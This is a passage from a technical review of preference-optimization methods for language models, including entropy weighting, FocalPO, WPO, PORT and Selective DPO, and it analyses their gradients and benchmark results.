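| Unsettled | 64 correct, errors split 32, 16 and 16 | 1.21 | 2.17 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
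| Stubborn | 8 correct, 120 with the same error | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 1.88 |

Entropy gives the easy and stubborn questions the same weight, although the model gets nearly all the easy ones right and nearly all the stubborn ones wrong. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage. They cite research in which models' confident answers were hard to change, and they argue that too much weight on stubborn questions can distort training. In their comparison, entropy worked best on both datasets. Weighting by the share of wrong answers came close, and weighting by the dominance of the most common error did worst.

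### The gains on GSM8K and MATH

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They used three losses: supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, DPO, and KTO, which learns from good and bad answers without pairing them. Before this training, the 1B model scored 46.2% on GSM8K and 28.5% on MATH, and the 8B model scored 82.8% and 50.4%.

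| Model and loss | GSM8K, unweighted | GSM8K, EAST | MATH, unweighted | MATH, EAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, fine-tuning | 50.1 | 51.8 | 28.4 | 29.4 |
| 1B, DPO | 50.2 | 51.9 | 28.7 | 29.7 |
| 1B, KTO | 53.0 | 53.0 | 28.8 | 29.9 |
| 8B, fine-tuning | 85.0 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| 8B, DPO | 84.6 | 85.4 | 50.1 | 50.9 |
| 8B, KTO | 83.9 | 85.1 | 48.9 | 51.0 |

EAST raised the score in eleven of the twelve comparisons, by 1.1 points on average. The largest gain was 2.1 points, where unweighted KTO had made the model worse than before training. Two baselines computed their weights from the token probabilities of the selected answers, one with perplexity and the other with a likelihood formula from the WPO method. They raised the score by only 0.3 and 0.2 points on average, although with DPO on the 8B model the perplexity weight came within 0.2 points of EAST on both datasets.

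These gains are small relative to the amount of tuning. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues also searched at least 16 values of $a$ between −3 and 3. For fine-tuning the 1B model, the results in the table match the best scores they plotted, and the highest of many noisy scores is likely to overstate the true accuracy.

The evidence for giving uncertain examples more weight, rather than less, is weaker still. On GSM8K, fine-tuning the 1B model with reversed weights ($a=-1$) gave 50.8%, also above the unweighted 50.1%. On MATH, reversed weights gave 28.1%, slightly below the unweighted 28.4%.

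### The opposite rule on the same measure

In *SEED-GRPO*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use answer-cluster entropy to make smaller updates on uncertain questions, reasoning that these may be beyond the model's current ability. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7B model trained this way averaged 54.7% over three runs and 56.6% in the best run, compared with 51.4% for the baseline without the entropy factor.

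Some of this gain probably comes from longer training, since the best run took 928 steps and the baseline took 400. After 384 steps, the entropy version was 1.4 points ahead on MATH but 3.3 points behind on AIME 2024, a gap equivalent to one question.

*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO and helps explain why neither rule is reliably better. Entropy measures how much the answers vary, but the model learns from differences in their rewards. If eight sampled answers are all different and all wrong, their entropy is the highest possible, 2.08, but every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing. If four answers are correct and the other four share one error, the entropy is only 0.69, but the rewards differ as much as they can. A rule that shrinks updates on all high-entropy questions therefore also shrinks useful ones. The opposite rule can give extra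 weight to questions from which the model learns nothing, but EAST avoids the worst cases by discarding questions that the model never answers correctly.

### Questions without a checkable answer

EAST's filter also guarantees that the recorded winner has the correct final result, though its reasoning may still be faulty. Giving an example extra weight therefore strengthens a label that is almost certainly right. Preference data usually lack this guarantee.

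Suppose the dataset records the vote of one randomly chosen annotator. DPO's push toward a given response then has mean $v-p$ and variance $v(1-v)$, where $v$ and $p$ both refer to that response.

For pair C, the Swahili question, $v=1$ and $p=0.5$, so the average push is 0.5 and the variance is 0. For a question of values that splits annotators evenly and leaves the model undecided, $v=p=0.5$, so the average push is 0 and the variance is 0.25, the highest possible. The model is equally uncertain in both cases. Doubling the weight doubles the average push and quadruples the variance. The model therefore learns the Swahili word faster, but on the question of values it only follows one annotator's choice more strongly.

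The entropy is also harder to define. Chen, Chen and colleagues note that grouping answers by final result may not suit open-ended problems without a unique answer. A trainer could group advice about family care by what it recommends, but the model may recommend the same thing almost every time even when people are split. Russo and colleagues found this pattern for moral dilemmas. EAST's rule would then give less weight to a question that people disagree about.

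The five example pairs show which pairs the rule weights more heavily if the binary entropy of $p$ replaces the entropy over sampled answers. The weights are computed with $a=1$, as if the five pairs were the whole dataset.

| Pair | p | Entropy in bits | Weight | Push under DPO | Weighted push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra) | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B (condolence) | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
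| C (Swahili) | 0.5 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.50 | 1.17 |
| D (wrong sum) | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| E (family duty) | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

C gains the most weight under EAST, whereas CW-PO drops it. D keeps two thirds of its weight, so it still trains the model toward the wrong sum, 41, although EAST in its original form would never record 41 as the winner. B and E, the two pairs on which people sincerely disagree, lose weight because the model is confident about them.

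*Aligning Medical Vision Language Models at the Capability Boundary* (2026) uses the outside weight $1-2|p-0.5|$ in a DPO variant for medical models that read images. If $p$ is the preference probability, this weight equals 1 minus CW-PO's weight, so pair C would get 1 and the other four pairs would each get 0.1.

### A null result in language modelling

In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested entropy weights without filtering for correct answers. He trained small language models one after another on BabiStories, a collection of simple stories, and combined their predictions in an ensemble. For each model after the first, he multiplied the loss at every token by $1+\gamma H$, where $H$ is the entropy of an earlier model's prediction at that token and $\gamma$ is a constant. He then rescaled the weights within each sequence.

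On Simple English Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, the ensemble had a cross-entropy of 7.65 ± 0.03 (lower is better). An ensemble of models that differed only in their random starting points had 7.68 ± 0.02, which is not significantly different. Giving extra weight only to the highest-entropy tokens also produced 7.65, and weighting by the earlier model's error, a form of focal loss, did no better.

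The setting differs too much from EAST's for the result to count as a failed replication. Yunis weighted tokens, not questions, and took the entropy from a different model. He wanted the ensemble's members to learn different things, and his data contained no preference pairs. But one of his explanations also applies to preference data. Some uncertain predictions are very hard to learn, and forcing a model to learn them may make its other predictions worse. In a story, for example, no model can reliably predict the name of a new character. Yunis also suggests that difficult examples already dominate the ordinary loss, so giving them extra weight leads to much the same solution.

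### Asking for a label instead of amplifying one

Researchers can also use uncertainty to choose which pairs people label, an approach called active preference learning. This differs from weighting because a new label adds information. Doubling the weight of a recorded vote counts the same vote twice, so it can't show whether another annotator would disagree. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, a second, independent vote will disagree with the first 48% of the time.

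*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes et al., 2024) combines this idea with DPO. In each round, the model generates two responses to each of many prompts, a scoring rule selects 128 pairs, GPT-4 labels them in place of a person, and DPO trains on all the labels collected so far. One rule selects the prompts for which the model's distribution over whole responses has the highest entropy. Another selects the pairs with the largest gap between the two responses' implicit rewards, where the model is most certain of its ranking. If the label contradicts that ranking, DPO makes a large correction.

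The second rule worked better. On film reviews, with 256 labels, the win rate against the original model was 82% for large gaps, 74% for high entropy and 76% for random selection. With 768 labels, the rates were 90%, 89% and 88%, in the same order. Combining the two rules reached 92% but did not help consistently on Reddit summaries. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) points out that favoring large gaps assumes a model at the start of training and a very small set of labels.

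Later work tried to target the model's ignorance more directly. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, found that simple estimates of epistemic uncertainty select redundant pairs. Their method also favours varied prompts, and it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two human preference datasets. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) found a similar problem with subjective emotion labels. Selecting examples by epistemic uncertainty concentrated on rare emotions and accuracy collapsed, while entropy-based and random selection remained stable.

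### CoAct

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, divide the labelling between the model and an outside judge. In each round, the model answers every question eight times. Its most common answer becomes the winner and its least common answer the loser. The method then uses 300 outside labels:

1. Half go to the pairs whose most common answer has the smallest share of the eight samples.
2. Half go to pairs on which the model is consistent but the question is unlike those it has already answered correctly, judging by the model's internal representations. The aim is to find confident errors.
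3. The remaining consistent pairs keep the model's own labels. The model also writes new questions, using ones it answered correctly as examples.

The judge was GPT-5, which also received the correct answers. The table shows accuracy after four rounds. WebInstruct contains physics problems.

| Model and data | Before training | Random selection | Highest entropy | Entropy, then smallest reward gap | CoAct |
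|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

CoAct had the highest final score in all six cases. Xu and colleagues report that it beat the strongest baseline by 4 to 8 points, but their table shows leads of 0.3 to 4.8. The WebInstruct test has only 156 questions, so CoAct's leads of 1.1 and 1.5 points on it amount to about two questions each.

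The gains seem to come mainly from the extra training data. With Llama-3-8B, CoAct trained on about 870 to 1,420 pairs per round, of which only 300 had outside labels. Without the self-labelled pairs and the new questions, it scored 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct, below the combined entropy rule on all three. The combined entropy baseline also differs from the rule Muldrew and colleagues proposed, because it selects pairs with the smallest reward gap instead of the largest.

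CoAct's search for confident errors worked. In the final round, 83% to 87% of the consistent pairs it selected had wrong labels, compared with 70% to 74% when Xu and colleagues chose the least consistent pairs from the same group. EAST would give little weight to questions the model consistently gets wrong, while CoAct has them checked.

Xu and colleagues tested only tasks with objective answers. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Muldrew and colleagues' combination of high entropy and large reward gaps on tasks without them: harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. They used models of up to 7B parameters, with reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. The method had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some training failures. With one safety reward model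 as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks under random selection, with large differences between runs, but almost nothing when the method selected the examples.

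## Focal loss and its reversal: FocalPO

EAST gives extra weight to questions on which a model's answers vary. Focal loss, an older method from image recognition, gives extra weight to examples that the model gets wrong. FocalPO applies focal loss to preference pairs but reverses the weighting, so that pairs the model already ranks correctly get more weight. Focal loss and FocalPO both set the weight from $p$, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label.

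### Focal loss in image recognition

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed the loss for programs that find objects in photographs. Such a program classifies about 100,000 regions of each image, and nearly all of them contain only background. The model soon classifies most of these correctly. Each one then has a small loss, but together they outweigh the few regions that contain an object. Lin and colleagues therefore multiplied the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as $p$ rises:

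$$L=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

With $\gamma=2$, the loss at $p=0.9$ falls to a hundredth of its usual value, while an example with $p$ below 0.5 keeps at least a quarter of its loss. This setting raised average precision from 31.1 to 34.0 on COCO, a standard set of photographs, while $\gamma=5$ reached only 32.2. Using an inside scale of 4 and dividing the loss by 4 also weakens the gradient on easy examples, and it reached 33.9, almost the same as the best focal loss.

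A robust loss reduces the influence of examples with large errors, and Lin and colleagues call focal loss its opposite. A mislabelled example has a large error, so focal loss suits data with reliable labels and far more easy examples than hard ones. Preference labels are less reliable, and DPO starts with every pair at $p=0.5$, so no pairs are easy at first.

Some methods for language models keep focal loss's original direction. *AdaJudge* (2026) uses the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ to train a reward model. *F-GRPO* (2026) uses focal weighting in reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by an average of 3.9 points across nine combinations of model and training algorithm.

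### Why FocalPO reverses the factor

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that DPO rarely corrects a pair that the reference model ranks wrongly, although DPO's gradient is largest when $p$ is low. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, took this as a reason to spend less effort on misranked pairs. Their loss is

$$L=-p^{\gamma}\log p$$

FocalPO first used focal loss with a negative exponent, $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$, but switched to $p^\gamma$ because the gradient often became undefined during training. With $\gamma=0.05$, either factor is 16% larger at $p=0.95$ than at $p=0.05$, but $(1-p)^{-\gamma}$ raises the weight of well-ranked pairs, while $p^\gamma$ lowers the weight of badly ranked ones.

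However, the ranking in the 2024 finding compares the model's probabilities for the two responses, while FocalPO's $p$ depends on how far those probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Suppose the reference model makes the loser $e^{30}$ times as probable as the winner, a gap of 0.15 per token on a log scale over 200 tokens. With $\beta=0.1$, training reverses this order only when the margin passes 3 ($p=0.95$), but FocalPO treats the pair as correctly ranked as soon as the margin passes 0. At the start of training, FocalPO's factor is the same for every pair, so it can't pick out those the reference model ranks wrongly.

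### The gradient and its change of sign

The derivative of $p=\sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $p(1-p)$. Applying the product rule to $-p^\gamma\log p$ gives the push on the margin:

$$-\frac{dL}{dm}=\gamma p^{\gamma-1}\log p\cdot p(1-p)+p^{\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{p}\cdot p(1-p)=p^{\gamma}(1-p)(1+\gamma\log p)$$

Here $1-p$ is the factor from DPO. The other two factors never exceed 1, so FocalPO never gives a pair more weight than DPO does. It favours correctly ranked pairs only by reducing the weight of incorrectly ranked pairs more.

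The factor $1+\gamma\log p$ is negative when $p$ is below $e^{-1/\gamma}$, so training on these pairs pushes the model further towards the recorded loser. This happens because the loss, $-p^\gamma\log p$, approaches 0 as $p$ approaches 0, so ranking a badly ranked pair even worse can reduce its loss.

| γ | Threshold for p | Margin at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000000002 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | −1.9 |
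| 1 | 0.37 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.4 |

Liu and colleagues use $\gamma=0.05$, for which the gradient reverses only below a margin of about −20, so the reversal has no practical effect. With the $\beta$ of 0.01 they use for one of the models, reaching that margin would require the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to fall by a factor of $e^{2000}$. With $\gamma=2$, the best value for images, training would push every pair the wrong way from the first step, because $p$ starts at 0.5 and the gradient reverses below 0.61. A trainer who wants a large $\gamma$ can treat $p^\gamma$ as a constant when computing the gradient, which makes the push $p^\gamma(1-p)$, which is never negative.

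For $\gamma=0.05$, FocalPO's gradient formula peaks at $p\approx0.10$, a margin of about −2.2, so the largest gradient weights still go to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Liu and colleagues instead describe the gradient as a bell-shaped curve that gives the highest weight to pairs with margins close to zero.

The next table gives the push for the five example pairs. The last column shows focal loss in its original direction.

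| Pair | p | DPO | FocalPO, γ = 0.05 | FocalPO, γ = 1 | Focal loss, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| B (condolence) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| C (Swahili) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| D (wrong sum) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.09 | 1.04 |
| E (family duty) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.09 | 1.04 |

At the published setting, FocalPO cuts the push of D and E by 27% and leaves A and B almost unchanged. D, which contains the wrong sum, still has 14 times the push of A, down from 19 times under DPO. With $\gamma=1$, FocalPO would train against the recorded labels of both D and E. When votes are split, $p^\gamma$ also distorts the vote share the model learns, as a later section explains.

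### FocalPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B on prompts from UltraFeedback. The preferences came from the reward model ArmoRM for Llama and from GPT-4 for Mistral. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Llama, length-controlled | Llama, raw | Mistral, length-controlled | Mistral, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
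| SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 21.5% | 21.4% |
| FocalPO | 54.7% | 49.8% | 23.9% | 20.4% |

FocalPO beat DPO on all four measures and SimPO on three. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, FocalPO scored 8.1 and DPO 8.0 with Llama, and both scored 7.4 with Mistral. In other tests of the Llama model, FocalPO scored higher than DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions (59.7 against 56.3), but lower on GSM8K, which tests mathematics (72.6 against 75.4).

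Llama's gain of 6.5 points is surprisingly large for such a small change to the gradient, and some of it may come from tuning or chance. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs, and they chose the best of four learning rates for each method they trained on Llama. In the MallowsPO experiments, tuning alone moved DPO's score by 15 points. Because AI models supplied all the labels, the results also don't show how FocalPO handles human disagreement.

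Liu and colleagues then compared both directions of the factor with DPO. Emphasizing incorrectly ranked pairs did worse than DPO, and emphasizing correctly ranked pairs did better. But they used $\gamma=1$ to emphasize incorrectly ranked pairs and $\gamma=0.05$ to emphasize correctly ranked ones, so the first emphasis was much stronger. It gives a pair with $p=0.05$ 212 times the gradient weight of a pair with $p=0.95$, compared with 19 times under DPO and 14 under FocalPO. If they had used $\gamma=0.05$ to emphasize incorrectly ranked pairs, the ratio would have been only 21. The comparison is therefore evidence against a very strong emphasis on incorrectly ranked pairs, but not against a mild one.

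Misranked pairs can be poor training examples even when their labels are correct. *OracleAnalyser* (2026), a system that interprets ancient Chinese inscriptions on bone, uses a variant of FocalPO because both responses in many of its hard pairs are partly correct. In *DynamicFocalPO*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) change the factor during training so that the model starts with correctly ranked pairs and gradually trains on harder ones. They report better results than FocalPO with the same two base models.

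### WPO: weighting by the probability of the responses

An earlier method, Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), also uses the model's own probabilities to weight examples. Most preference datasets contain other models' responses, so WPO gives less weight to responses that the model in training would rarely write. FocalPO's $p$ compares the two responses with each other, whereas WPO's weight is low when the model would write neither of them, whichever one it prefers.

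WPO's weight comes from a thought experiment in which a trainer repeatedly samples two responses from the current model and keeps them only if the dataset contains that pair. Each pair would then appear in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. This product is tiny for long responses, so WPO replaces each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the product of the two means.

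This simple version would penalize open-ended prompts, where even the model's own responses consist of low-probability tokens. WPO therefore divides each token's probability by the expected probability of a token sampled at that position. If ten tokens are equally likely, both probabilities are 0.1, so the ratio is 1. The correction largely removes the variation in entropy that MallowsPO uses as its signal. The correction raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.0% to 24.4%.

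DPO scored 20.6% in the same test, with a standard deviation of 0.7 over five random seeds. WPO's standard deviation was 1.4. FocalPO used the same training settings for Mistral, so its score of 23.9% is probably not due to chance. FocalPO's results table omits WPO, which had a slightly higher length-controlled score than FocalPO and a higher raw score (23.7% against 20.4%). With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, WPO scored 33.8% and DPO 28.2%.

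Weighting by the loser's probability alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the winner's alone usually did worse than DPO. But using only the loser's probability would be risky with mislabelled pairs. In pair D, the recorded loser is the correct answer, "42", which the model is likely to write, so D would get more weight than a correctly labelled pair with "41" as the loser. The full method gives both pairs the same weight.

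*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats WPO's weight as a reasonable heuristic but not a proper correction for data from another model. A proper correction would divide a response's probability under the current model by its probability under the model that wrote it. WPO omits this division, and the omission is correct only if the model that wrote the responses was equally likely to write every response.

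### WPO in text-to-speech

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, October 2026) tested WPO on text-to-speech models. The winner in each pair was expert speech, either a human recording or the output of a stronger model, and the loser was the trained model's own attempt. It compared WPO with DPO and with two losses, APO-zero and NCA, that score the winner and the loser separately. The table shows the CosyVoice model's word error rate on recordings from the LibriTTS dataset, where lower is better.

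| Method | Human recordings, β = 0.1 | Human recordings, β = 0.01 | Synthetic speech, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.87% | 3.87% | 3.87% |
| DPO | 4.59% | 29.78% | 3.27% |
| WPO | 4.81% | 25.57% | 3.22% |
| APO-zero | 3.73% | 3.77% | 3.32% |
| NCA | 3.76% | 3.67% | 3.62% |

WPO worked in the same cases as DPO and failed in the same cases. With human recordings, both methods did worse than the untrained model, and both collapsed at $\beta=0.01$, the value used for text in the WPO paper. With a second speech model, GPT-SoVITS, human recordings raised the error rate from 9.50% to 13.03% under WPO and to 18.12% under DPO. Vu and colleagues treat these figures as point estimates, so the small differences may be due to chance.

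The weight may have made so little difference because of how the pairs were built. In every pair, the preferred response comes from an outside source and the rejected one from the model itself, so the weights probably vary less than they would in a dataset with many kinds of pair. If the weights reduce every pair's influence by a similar amount, the pairs' relative influence hardly changes.

### When a lower weight reduces the error: PORT

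None of these experiments shows when a trainer should reduce a pair's weight. In *PORT* (November 2026), Zhu, Wei and colleagues derived a condition for this. They assume that each pair has a truly better response and that annotators record the other one as better with probability $\eta$. These errors make the average gradient differ from the one that clean labels would give, and reweighting helps if it brings the two closer.

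For a single pair, let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the truly better response. With a clean label, DPO's push towards that response is $1-p$. Noisy labels lower the average push to $1-p-\eta$, as calculated in the previous section.

If $\eta$ is greater than $1-p$, the average push points the wrong way, so a lower weight reduces the error. If $\eta$ is less than $1-p$, the push points the right way but is too weak, so a lower weight increases the error. Reducing the weight therefore helps only when the annotators' labels are noisier than the model's own predictions.

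Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole dataset and small changes in weight. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary. If annotators flip a constant share of labels at random, the condition fails at the start of training, when $1-p$ is 0.5 for every pair. With 20% of labels flipped, it holds only once the average of $1-p$ falls below 0.2. If errors are more common on close comparisons, the condition holds when annotators are less certain than the model, and reweighting has no benefit when they are equally certain. This second case assumes the model's margins are the true ones, so it does not cover pairs on which the model is wrong.

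The single-pair rule gives clear answers for the five examples if the majority's choice counts as the truth.

| Pair | Share of votes against the majority (η) | Model's probability against the majority (1 − p) | Does a lower weight reduce the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | no |
| B | 0.4 | 0.05 | yes |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| D | 0.1 | 0.05 | yes |
| E | 0.3 | 0.05 | yes |

FocalPO reduces the weight of D and E, in line with the rule, but it also slightly reduces C's. It leaves B's almost unchanged because B has the same $p$ as A. A trainer rarely knows $\eta$, and a trainer with enough votes to estimate it can use the votes directly. The rule also treats the minority's view in E as an error, because the theory assumes that only one ranking is correct.

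PORT replaces the unknown quantities with a proxy. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the model gives them, then compares the ranks of the winner's and loser's tokens at each position. Where the loser's token ranks much higher, PORT gives that position less weight. In a test on 8,752 tokens, this difference in rank correlated at 0.45 with the noise-weighted gradient size that the theory requires. The proof also assumes that swapping the winner and the loser leaves the weight unchanged, but PORT's weights do change, so the guarantee does not strictly cover the method.

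With the published settings, the token weights lie between 1.11 and 2.02, and equal ranks give a weight of 1.5. These weights multiply the terms inside the margin, so a typical token's weight of 1.5 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by half.

Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions, and used GPT to judge the results. With Llama-2-7B, PORT's win rate was 67.6%, compared with 56.8% for DPO and 64.8% for SamS, which selects the pairs to train on. With Qwen3-4B, PORT reached 53.6% and SamS 53.8%. The main comparisons do not include a constant weight of 1.5, so they do not show how much of PORT's gain over DPO comes from identifying unreliable tokens.

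## Ordering and selecting pairs by difficulty

FocalPO recomputes each pair's weight from the current model at every step. A trainer can instead measure each pair's difficulty before the main training run. Curriculum learning uses this measurement to order the pairs, usually from easy to hard, while selection uses it to drop some of them.

Ordering and selection are both outside weights. Let $w_i(t)$ be the weight of pair $i$ at training step $t$. A curriculum sets $w_i(t)$ to 1 when the pair's turn comes and to 0 otherwise, so every pair has the same total weight over the run. Selection sets $w_i(t)$ to 0 at every step for the dropped pairs.

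Order can still change a pair's total influence, because most trainers lower the learning rate as training goes on. If the rate falls to zero along a half cosine, the first half of the pairs gets 82% of the total step size. Training from easy to hard pairs therefore also gives the hard ones less weight.

### How Selective DPO measures difficulty

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) began by recording when a model learns each pair, defined as the earliest step after which the implicit reward margin stays above 0.4, a preference probability of about 0.6. They tracked 300 test pairs over 40 runs, using four models and different samples of training data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order across runs.

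Finding this step for a whole dataset would mean testing the model after every update. Their method, Selective DPO, uses a cheaper measure, the loss on pairs that a model has not trained on:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train one model on each half with DPO.
2. Compute each pair's DPO loss with the model that trained on the other half.
3. Repeat this with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair.
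4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss, and train the final model on them from easy to hard.

The average loss correlated with the average learning step at 0.92 to 0.93. Because the scoring model has never seen the pair, a high loss means that the rest of the dataset predicts the pair's label poorly. Filtering by a weak model's confidence drops the pairs where that model rates the two responses about equally, whereas Selective DPO first drops the pairs whose labels the scoring models most strongly contradict.

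### The gain from dropping the hardest half

For UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues kept the easiest 50% of pairs. The table compares the result with DPO and with WPO, which weights pairs by how likely the model is to write their responses.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | WPO | 24.4% | 23.7% | 16.7% |
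| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | WPO | 23.1% | 22.2% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

The large gains over DPO are measured against DPO scores from an earlier paper. In the WPO experiments, which seem to use the same Mistral setting, DPO had a length-controlled score of 20.6%, which would reduce the gain from 12 points to 6.5. Gao and colleagues also chose the 50% cutoff using AlpacaEval's own 805 test prompts, although with a different judge.

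Some of Selective DPO's advantage comes from length. Gao and colleagues note that it tends to favour longer responses. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. With Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO had a raw win rate of 30.4%, compared with 16.8% for DPO, but its length-controlled win rate was slightly lower (8.9% against 9.4%). With Mistral-7B, its raw rate was also higher than DPO's and its length-controlled rate lower.

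Dropping hard pairs can also weaken a model's skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues explain that many mathematics pairs are hard, and that the model often gave a correct answer in the wrong format. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with DPO.

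### Why hard pairs lower performance

Gao and colleagues compared three ways of training on preference pairs, using four models and two datasets. Training on all pairs in random order did worst. Training on only the easy pairs worked about equally well whether they were sorted or shuffled, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, not from the order.

They then tested whether hard pairs hurt performance because they are mislabeled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k, a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, Mistral-7B's performance still fell once training reached those pairs. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, they reversed only the labels that the reward model ArmoRM contradicted, which raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by just 0.3 points with Mistral-7B and 0.9 with Llama-3-8B.

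Reversing a whole group of labels can only show whether most of them are wrong. If 30% of the labels are wrong, reversing the whole group makes 70% wrong. The result therefore suggests that fewer than half of the labels in the hardest 40% are wrong, but errors could still be common.

The examples in the paper's appendix support this reading. Near the 60th percentile of difficulty, the labels are correct but the tasks need particular skills, such as adding very large numbers or translating from Japanese into Filipino. These pairs resemble pair C, the Swahili question. Among the most difficult pairs, Gao and colleagues describe some labels as likely errors. In one of these pairs, the possible answers are yes, no and impossible to say. The recorded winner is a long, gushing reply, and the loser is just "Yes."

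Gao and colleagues argue that hard pairs hurt performance because they exceed the model's capacity. They trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, ordered from easy to hard, and estimated where performance peaked. The 3B model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, the 7B model with 71% and the 14B model with 81%. If wrong labels were the only problem, the best cutoff would probably not depend so much on model size. However, these peaks come from curves fitted to scattered results, and wrong labels may also harm larger models less.

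The experiments did not support two other explanations. Mixing random pairs into each batch, so that the model kept seeing easy ones, did not prevent the decline, and neither did raising or lowering the learning rate.

High loss is weak evidence of a noisy label because it also marks correct pairs that the model cannot yet learn from. Reversing the labels of high-loss pairs would make many of these correct pairs wrong. Dropping the pairs is safer because the trainer does not need to know why each one is hard. But the right cutoff depends on the model, so a trainer who moves to a larger model should measure it again. Difficulty scores from a 3B model were somewhat less useful for training a 7B model than the 7B model's own scores.

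### Curricula based on other signals

Earlier curricula for preference training ordered pairs by the gap in quality between the two responses. *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Curri-DPO, a 2024 method that trains on pairs with larger gaps first. Gao and colleagues note that the reported results for Curri-DPO were good, but that it also used several pairs per prompt and updated its reference model during training, so the order may not explain the gain. They also cite a study that sorted pairs by prompt length and by attention scores and found no clear benefit.

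Li, Geng and colleagues measure the difficulty of each prompt as well as each pair in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026; method first appeared in April 2025). For prompt difficulty, they sample ten responses to each prompt, compute each response's perplexity with a separate language model, and take the standard deviation of the perplexities. Like the entropy scale in MallowsPO, this measures how varied the plausible responses are. For pair difficulty, they use the gap between GPT-4's quality scores for the two responses. The two measures are almost uncorrelated (0.12 on UltraFeedback).

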